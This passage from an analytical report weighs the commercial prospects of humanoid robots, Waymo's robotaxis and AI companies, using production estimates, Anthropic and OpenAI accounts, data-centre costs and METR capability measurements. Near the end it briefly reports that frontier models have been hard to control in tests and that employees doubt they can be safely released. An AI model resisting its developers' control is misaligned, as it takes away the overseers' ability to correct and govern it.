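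His forecasting record is good, but it is easier to achieve than it looks. In January 2018 he predicted that driverless taxis would not reach ten large American cities before 2025 or fifty before 2028. The first prediction held, and the second almost certainly will. But most of his predictions take the form "no earlier than" a given date, so they also come true if the event never happens. His record could therefore show that he is too pessimistic, but it can hardly show that he is too optimistic.

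One of Brooks's predictions already looks too pessimistic. He said that no driverless taxi service would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point, even within a limited area, before 2032. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, now offers something very close to that. Brooks still treats the question as open because people help Waymo's cars remotely, and because one car dropped him somewhere other than his house despite twenty minutes on the phone to customer support. Passengers who usually reach their chosen destination may not find these objections convincing, but the remote help does affect the service's costs.

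### The case for a rapid scale-up

Optimists consider what would happen if the robots did work. Todd assumes that a humanoid costs $100,000 and that the cost falls 20 per cent with each doubling of production, so ten doublings would bring it to about $10,000. A robot that lasts three years and works day and night would then cost about 40 cents an hour. Repairs would roughly double that, and electricity would add 3 cents. Running the AI might cost $10 an hour at first, but Todd expects more efficient algorithms to make that negligible within six years. He thinks demand could reach a billion robots a year if they cost under $1 an hour.

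The hourly cost depends more on how many hours the robot works than on the learning rate. At a learning rate of 12 per cent per doubling, as in Unitree's case, the robot would cost about $28,000 after ten doublings. That works out to a little over $2 an hour with repairs, still far below most wages in rich countries. If it worked only one eight-hour shift on weekdays, its hourly cost would be about four times as high.

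Todd considers converting car factories to make robots. The world builds about 90 million cars a year, each weighing around 1.5 tonnes. If the factories made 80-kilogram robots instead, and produced half as much by weight, they could make about 840 million a year. He thinks the switch might take less than five years, as it did when American car companies began making aircraft and tanks in the Second World War.

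Weight is a poor guide to how hard something is to build, because much of a car is pressed steel, whereas a humanoid is mostly joints. Denain and Rivière looked at factories and parts separately. They estimated that if demand surged hugely at the end of 2027, humanoid output could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Output would then have to double every three and a half months to go from 10 million to a billion in the two more years Todd's timetable allows.

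Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note its publisher calls rough, considers robots that build more robots. American manufacturers produce goods worth about half the value of their buildings and machines each year, so in principle they could duplicate their equipment in two years. Forethought guesses that superhuman AI managers could make factories two to four times as productive, which would shorten the first doubling to a year or less. By comparison, the most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

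Manufacturers mostly make food, medicine, cars and other goods that cannot be used to build things, so switching production to machine tools would take time. Forethought's estimate also assumes that robots can do every job in the supply chain. If people still had to do a tenth of the work, the robot workforce could grow only as fast as companies could hire people.

All of these estimates assume a level of robot capability that they do not forecast. Denain and Rivière start by assuming that robots can do most manual tasks, and Todd notes that today's robots barely have the dexterity of a toddler. Their historical comparisons, such as fighter planes, synthetic rubber and military drones, come from wars, when governments had already decided to buy. Building factories does not guarantee sales, as Concorde's makers found. Agility designed its Oregon plant to make up to 10,000 robots a year, but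 by November 2026 it had built about ten of the model it hopes to sell in large numbers.

### Self-driving cars as a test

Self-driving cars are robots that have already been through an investment surge and a slump. Brooks first heard a talk about one driving on a freeway near Munich in 1987. By 2022 the industry had spent roughly $100 billion, and many companies had missed promises to offer driverless rides by about 2020. That October, Ford and Volkswagen withdrew from Argo AI, which closed. General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion.

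Anyone who declared driverless taxis a commercial failure in 2022 would have been too early. Oh reports that Waymo's paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 a week in March 2026, which means they doubled about every six and a half months. By late November 2026, Waymo had 4,488 vehicles in 15 American metropolitan areas and was driving 6 million driverless miles a week, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. That mileage is still only about one ten-thousandth of the distance Americans drive.

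Waymo calculates that its cars were in 82 per cent fewer crashes that caused injuries than human drivers, over 270 million miles in five metropolitan areas. The company chose the method, but the difference is large enough that moderate errors in the method would not reverse the result.

Driverless cars still have trouble with unusual situations. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly driven into construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Later that month it recalled its whole fleet to fix this fault and another, in which cars did not stay stopped for police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo has not published a higher figure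 for weekly rides since March, and FutureSearch thinks it is very unlikely to reach its target of a million weekly rides by the end of the year.

Alphabet does not publish Waymo's costs, so it is uncertain whether the rides make money. At 500,000 rides a week, each car provides about 16 a day. If the average fare is $20, each car brings in $116,000 a year. If a car with its sensors costs $150,000 and lasts five years, and charging, cleaning, insurance and depot staff cost another $46,000 a year, each car earns $40,000 a year after these costs. To earn 10 per cent a year on the $16 billion that Waymo (2026) raised in February, the company would need 40,000 such cars, nine times its present fleet.

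Brooks says the rate of human intervention will determine whether self-driving cars are profitable. Keeping one remote helper on duty day and night takes about 4.4 employees, or $264,000 a year if each costs $60,000. This adds about $7,000 to the yearly cost of each car if one helper can look after 40 cars, but $26,000 if one can look after only ten. The higher figure would cut each car's contribution from $40,000 to about $14,000 and nearly triple the fleet Waymo needs. Staff costs that grew with sales also held back expert systems.

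Self-driving cars had two advantages that humanoids lack. People already paid for taxi rides, so the market existed, and a car only had to drive safely to do the whole job. Yet Waymo, which began as a Google project, took more than a decade after its first road tests to carry passengers in large numbers, and it survived partly because Alphabet could keep funding it.

### How humanoids compare with the earlier cases

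The table shows how humanoids, robotaxis and robot vacuum cleaners score on the six factors used earlier to compare the four failed technologies with the ones that beat them.

| Technology | Cost against the incumbent | Unit size | Infrastructure needed | Who paid | Side effects on others | Niche to grow from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | − dearer for most jobs so far | ± small but complex | + existing workplaces | ± investors, governments | ± falls, lost jobs | ± laboratories, shows |
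| Robotaxis | ± unpublished | + ordinary cars with sensors | + existing roads | ± Alphabet, investors | ± fewer injuries, blocked roads | + city taxi rides |
| Robot vacuum cleaners | + cheaper than a cleaner | + small, standard | + ordinary homes | + customers | + few | + tidy floors |

Like battery cars, humanoids use many parts that other industries already pay for, including batteries, cameras and small motors. Hands are the main exception, since no large market has yet paid for a cheap, durable robot hand with a good sense of touch. Laboratories that buy Unitree's robots may help develop one, because many of them study this problem.

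A humanoid's main selling point is that it fits workplaces designed for people, so a customer can start with one robot, whereas the buyer of a hydrogen car needs a network of fueling stations. But Concorde could also use existing infrastructure, in its case airports, and it still failed commercially.

The choice of incumbent for comparison matters more for humanoids than for any of the earlier cases. Humanoids compete not only with human workers but also with conveyor belts, fixed arms and wheeled robots. These machines are cheaper for any task that repeats often enough to justify designing equipment for it, and better AI will improve them too. Humanoids are competitive only at tasks that are too varied for a specialized machine but simple enough for a humanoid's hands. This range could be very wide if dexterity improves, but it seems narrow at present.

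### What would favour each side?

Total shipments over the next few years will be weak evidence for either view, because both optimists and sceptics expect them to rise. Even Brooks thinks there will be plenty of humanoid robots fifteen years from now, though he expects them to look like neither today's models nor people. State of AI suggests watching whether customers renew their contracts, how many hours the robots work and how often people must intervene. The thresholds in the table are judgments, but each one separates the two views better than a shipment count does.

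| Observation | Would favour a broad market | Would favour failure or long delay |
|---|---|---|
| Agility's plan for about 800 new robots in 2027 | Several hundred in paid use by the end of 2028 | A few dozen, mostly at companies that own its shares |
| GXO's return on its humanoids | A profit by 2028 and larger orders | Trials end without new orders |
| Share of humanoids going to factories and warehouses, 18 per cent in early 2026 | More than half by 2029 | Still below a quarter |
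| Human help per robot | Companies publish it, and it falls | Companies keep it secret |
| Waymo's service | More than a million rides a week, with freeways reopened | Little growth through 2027 |

Tesla is converting its plant in Fremont, California, to build its Optimus humanoid, according to HumanoidMegaHub. This will test Todd's argument about car factories, because the time from conversion to steady output would show whether such a factory adapts easily. Tesla's robot sales to other companies would be even more informative, since a carmaker can always use unsold robots in its own plants.

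Wheeled robots could also prove both sides partly wrong. If most factory orders go to machines with two arms on a rolling base, robots may take over a great deal of manual work while walking humanoids survive only in laboratories and on stage.

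## Is AI likely to follow the same path?

Few customers want humanoid robots for work yet, but many already want AI software for it. The leading products are large language models, neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text and can then write, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer.

AI could still disappoint in several ways. It could fail to win a broad market, as Concorde did, or win one and still lose its investors' money, as Britain's railways did. It could also sell well and earn a profit but never replace most skilled work, which would disappoint some forecasters more than customers. By late 2026, it looked very unlikely that AI would fail to find a market, but heavy losses for investors were quite possible. Well-informed people disagreed sharply about whether it would replace most skilled work.

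### Who pays for AI?

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published its accounts on 26 October 2026, when it filed to go public. Its revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, fourteen times as much as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). It had 11,900 customers paying more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025.

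*Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives the next quarter's results from an amended filing. The figures for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, were leaked from a call with investors and come from 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2025 | $1.4 billion | about $3.8 billion |
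| Revenue, April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Operating loss in that last quarter | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Customers | 11,900 paying over $100,000 a year | over 100 million paying users |

Anthropic's lead comes partly from accounting, because it counts all of cloud companies' sales of its models, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some sales of its models. Most of OpenAI's users pay nothing. The company reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and if it still has at least that many, at most about one in eight pays.

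MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from metered use, in which customers pay for each token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. Such revenue is much better evidence of demand than the airlines' reservations for Concorde, because a company that finds the model useless can stop paying almost at once.

A technology also fails commercially if it needs a continuing subsidy, and OpenAI's investors are providing a very large one. The company spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter. If every AI company had similar accounts, sales figures would be weak evidence of commercial success, because people buy more of almost any product when investors cover half the price.

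Anthropic's accounts are more reassuring. Its operating loss included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations. Without those charges, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8 per cent of revenue, after counting the shares it gives its staff as pay. Anthropic prefers a figure of 15 per cent, which also excludes the cost of those shares.

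Some of the demand for AI may be circular, because start-ups buy a lot of it with venture capital, much as DARPA bought Lisp machines with research money. Nobody outside the companies knows how large this share is. But even without a quarter of its revenue, Anthropic would still take in nine times what it did a year earlier. At third-quarter rates, Anthropic and OpenAI together take in $108 billion a year. Expert systems brought in $74 million in 1985, so the two companies sell nearly 500 times as much after adjusting for inflation.

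### What happens to the price?

Training a language model is a fixed cost, but each answer adds a marginal cost, mostly for electricity and time on expensive chips. This makes AI more expensive to copy than a spreadsheet, but still far cheaper than an expert system, because a bank and a factory can use the same model without paying specialists to fill it with rules. Tully reports that Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025, and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

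The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen very fast. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a test of general knowledge. That price fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, halving about every three months. By comparison, the price of battery packs took fifteen years to fall by 93 per cent.

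Falling prices benefit customers but make it harder for sellers to maintain revenue. A company that kept selling the same model while its price halved every three months would need sixteen times as much use after a year to keep its revenue level. It must therefore keep training better models, as Lisp machine makers had to keep designing faster processors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan to use AI to speed up AI research and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

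So far, growth in use has more than made up for the price cuts. Nolan reports that lower prices and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters, while its revenue rose by $5.4 billion.

### Can the data centres pay for themselves?

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year. That is a little over 2 per cent of American GDP, compared with the 7 per cent of British GDP that went into railways in 1847.

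We can roughly estimate the revenue needed to justify this. Suppose $600 billion of the year's spending is for AI. Google puts 65 per cent of its money into servers and networking, which it expects to last six years, and the rest into data centres with useful lives of seven to forty years. Suppose all four companies divide their spending the same way, the buildings last twenty years and the owners want to earn 10 per cent a year. Suppose also that electricity, repairs and staff cost another $26 billion a year, and that AI companies pass half their revenue to the data centres' owners, which is close to the share Anthropic passed on in the second quarter.

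| If the servers last | Owners need each year | Customers must spend each year | Compared with Anthropic's and OpenAI's present revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $140 billion | $280 billion | 2.6 times |
| 4 years | $174 billion | $350 billion | 3.2 times |
| 3 years | $208 billion | $415 billion | 3.8 times |

The two companies' revenue would pass $280 billion in about seven months if it kept growing by nearly 50 per cent a quarter, or in about sixteen months if it only doubled each year. The last column also overstates the gap, because Google, Microsoft and others sell AI too. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that revenue at Google's cloud business more than doubled in a year and that Microsoft still could not meet all the demand for its cloud services.

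But the table covers only one year's spending. If the four companies spent as much every year for six years, customers would eventually have to pay $1.7 trillion a year, well above the roughly $1 trillion the world spends on advertising. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027 alone. Still, $1.7 trillion is less than 3 per cent of the about $60 trillion that workers worldwide are paid each year, so the data centres could recover their cost even if AI never replaced most skilled work.

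The greater danger is building too early. Companies that laid too much fibre in the 1990s went bankrupt, but the fibre stayed usable until it was needed. A server that sits idle for a year loses a sixth of its six-year life, and newer chips reduce the value of the remaining five years. The four companies also have less room for error than before, because the cash they had left after investment fell by 70 per cent over twelve months, to $62 billion.

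Anthropic has taken on a similar risk through its contracts. By November it had committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, and Tully found that it could not cancel 70 per cent of the $630 billion in contracts listed in the October filing. If the $895 billion is spread over ten years, it comes to about $90 billion a year, more than the company's current annual revenue of $68 billion. At the second quarter's ratio of revenue to computing, those payments would support sales of about $186 billion.

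Buying too little capacity also costs money. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, traces the quarterly loss to computing that Anthropic rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under a long contract. Anthropic also has time to correct mistakes because, according to Mowshowitz, it still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

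### Are AI shares in a bubble?

Shareholders who pay too much for their shares can lose money even if the data centres are profitable. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed in November 2026. It had aimed for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). An investor who buys at that valuation and eventually wants yearly profits equal to 5 per cent of the price needs Anthropic to earn $70 billion a year. If it keeps 30 cents of each dollar of sales as profit, it must sell $233 billion a year, about 3.4 times as much as now.

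That growth is possible, but the margin may be harder to achieve. OpenAI is losing $11 billion a quarter while it cuts prices to win back customers, and economists have found that innovating companies usually keep only a few per cent of the value they create.

The economist Brent Goldfarb, who wrote *Bubbles and Crashes* with David Kirsch, told the journalist Brian Merchant in 2025 that AI scored eight out of eight on his and Kirsch's scale for identifying bubbles.

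Access to shares, one of their four conditions for a bubble, has become easier since he gave that score. In 2025 most outsiders could bet on AI only through chip makers and large companies with many other businesses. Then Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered the public 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that they closed the first day at just over $97, 17 per cent above the final offer price. This implies an offer price of about $83, above the range the company had estimated two days before trading began.

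Forecasts have also been unreliable. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. A gap that large suggests that outsiders can't yet judge what the company is worth.

However, investors have been more selective about AI than buyers usually are in a mania like that of the 1840s. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13 per cent of its value in one day in October, partly because shareholders feared that AI would take business from its search engine. American share indexes were at a seven-month low when Anthropic listed.

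People would have good reason to stop believing that AI is a bubble if AI companies began to pay for new data centres from customer revenue and their shares held their value through a year of falling prices. Idle data centres, or an attempt by Anthropic to renegotiate its contracts, would be a reason to worry that it is one. Neither result would be strong evidence of whether people will use AI, since radio spread after radio companies' shares had lost 97 per cent of their value.

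### Are the models as brittle as expert systems?

The heating program described earlier diagnosed a leak in August because nobody had written a rule about summer. A current language model, given the same report of cold radiators and wet carpet, can respond with a question about whether the heating is switched on. It still makes mistakes, some of them strange, but programmers do not have to foresee each situation.

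The best-known measure of this progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The best public models managed about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, with the length doubling about every 3.6 months.

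Few employers would accept work that fails half the time. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested in 2025 that a model might be equally likely to go wrong in each minute of a task. In that case, a model that completes 27-hour tasks half the time would complete nine-hour tasks about 80 per cent of the time, and would be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks of about 23 minutes or less. In METR's earlier results, task length fell even faster as the required reliability rose. Such a model is valuable where someone can easily check the result, and much less valuable where a hidden mistake would do harm.

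AI has also solved problems whose answers could not have been in its training data. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the hardest cases of a logic problem called 3-SAT take exponentially long to solve. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes the result, which came with a machine-checked proof.

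No expert system could have done this. But mathematics and programming are unusual because a computer can check answers automatically, so a model can practice endlessly. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in these two fields and may not extend to others.

METR's newer tests support this caution. Its staff asked models to design new ways of evaluating AI and judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

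Impressive ability does not guarantee profit. Concorde performed superbly but lost money, and OpenAI cannot charge anyone for using its proof about points on a flat surface. Such proofs matter commercially because they make it less likely that AI will be limited, as expert systems were, to what people have already written down.

### Does more code mean more software?

Programmers took up AI early, so their output is a good place to look for economic effects. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

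A simple model shows how a large gain in coding speed can become a small gain in releases. Suppose a release takes 100 hours of work, with 36 spent writing code and 64 on everything else, such as testing and deciding what to build. If programmers write code 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, the 36 hours shrink to 13 and the release takes 77 hours. The same staff can then produce 30 per cent more releases. Even if writing code took no time, the other 64 hours would remain, and releases could rise by only 56 per cent.

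*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. This suggests that careless code was not the main problem, although developers may have met the target partly by splitting their work into smaller changes.

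Such results fit *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect laws, habits and the need for reliability to slow AI in the same way, and many people to end up supervising it. Their reasoning resembles Brooks's about robots, but they are not predicting a commercial failure, since electricity, their comparison, had an enormous market.

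Anthropic's twelvefold growth in a year is hard to reconcile with the view that AI is spreading slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that a company may buy AI quickly but spend years learning to organise itself around it. Their argument would be less convincing if software releases and sales began to grow as fast as the amount of code written, or if hospitals, banks and courts let AI make important decisions without a person checking them.

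### What could keep AI off the market?

Electricity is the most visible physical limit. If a data centre that draws one gigawatt costs $50 billion, then $600 billion buys data centres that draw twelve gigawatts, about twice the average demand of New York City. Suppliers already struggle to meet demand, and Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. Local people can also object to data centres, as they did to sonic booms, and OpenAI has begun a campaign to change voters' views of them. Unlike Concorde, a data centre can serve customers from a place where it annoys few people.

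Lawsuits have so far cost AI companies money but have not stopped them. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for copying pirated books, about eight days of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A court order to halt development would be more serious. On 12 November 2026 several nonprofit groups sued five AI companies in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, as Claims Journal reports in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

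The American government has already stopped sales of AI models once. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it let them return on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of another model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although the president's order disclaims any licence requirement. Nuclear ships needed permission from one port after another, whereas a single decision in Washington can open or close a far larger market, so approval is quicker to obtain and more damaging to lose. Anthropic's revenue still more than doubled in the quarter when its models were withdrawn.

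AI developers' own doubts about safety have no close precedent among the earlier cases. Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reports that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models, which have been hard to control in tests. Some think engineers can fix the problem, while others want training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back.

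If every leading company stopped at today's models, customers could still use them, so AI would keep its market. Investors would suffer much more, because they are paying for data centres on the assumption that better models will follow. If only one cautious company stopped, its rivals would soon undercut it.

The table scores AI on the same six factors as the earlier technologies.

| Factor | Score for AI | Reason |
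|---|---|---|
| Cost against the incumbent | + | far cheaper than a person for many tasks that are easy to check |
| Unit size | ± | an answer costs little, a data centre costs billions |
| Infrastructure needed | ± | users already own phones and computers, but sellers need chips and power |
| Who paid | ± | customers pay a growing share, investors the rest |
| Side effects on others | − | misuse, lost jobs, safety fears |
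| Niche to grow from | + | programmers |

AI has a plus for cost, the factor that best separated the earlier successes from the failures. It also needs little from its first customers, since a programmer can try a new model within minutes of its release. Court orders and government limits threaten AI more than complaints about side effects do, because they can stop sales.

### Could AI soon replace most skilled work?

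The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Its forecasters put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. They have sharply shortened their timetable, whereas promoters of the nuclear-powered bomber kept postponing its first flight.

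Their main evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that AI abilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

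If AI speeds up AI research, the research could produce better AI, which could speed it up further. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this loop into three steps. Better models do more research work, more work produces more research progress, and that progress produces better models. Davidson now thinks the first step is much stronger than before, but is less sure about the second, because researchers also need computers to run experiments.

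If experiments that can't be sped up take a third of a research project's time, even instant thinking can only make the project three times as fast. A doubling of speed would rule out a bottleneck that takes up more than half the time, but not a smaller one. Davidson therefore takes the METR report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating.

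Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, expects a longer wait. He has long stressed the same shortage of computing power for experiments. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gave about a 20 per cent chance that an accelerating loop would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for the automation of all work is 2040.

The two camps disagree less than their dates suggest. Erdil puts the chance that the loop takes off at 20 per cent. Evidence that is four times as likely if it takes off as if it doesn't would raise his estimate to 50 per cent. Research that kept getting faster at a company whose stock of chips had stopped growing would be such evidence. The AI Futures Project would have to revise its forecast if the task lengths METR measures began to double much more slowly, or if the leading companies still depended on their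 human researchers at the end of 2028.

Even AI that outperformed experts would not replace them all at once. Some skilled work is manual and depends on better robots, some requires a licensed person to take responsibility, and some customers will prefer a human. Revenue is also a poor measure of how much work AI has taken over from people. If AI work is priced at a tenth of what people would charge, the $108 billion that Anthropic and OpenAI take in each year corresponds to about $1.1 trillion of human labour, or nearly 2 per cent of the world's wages. Some of that is work nobody would have paid a person to do, so the share of jobs that AI has replaced is probably much smaller.
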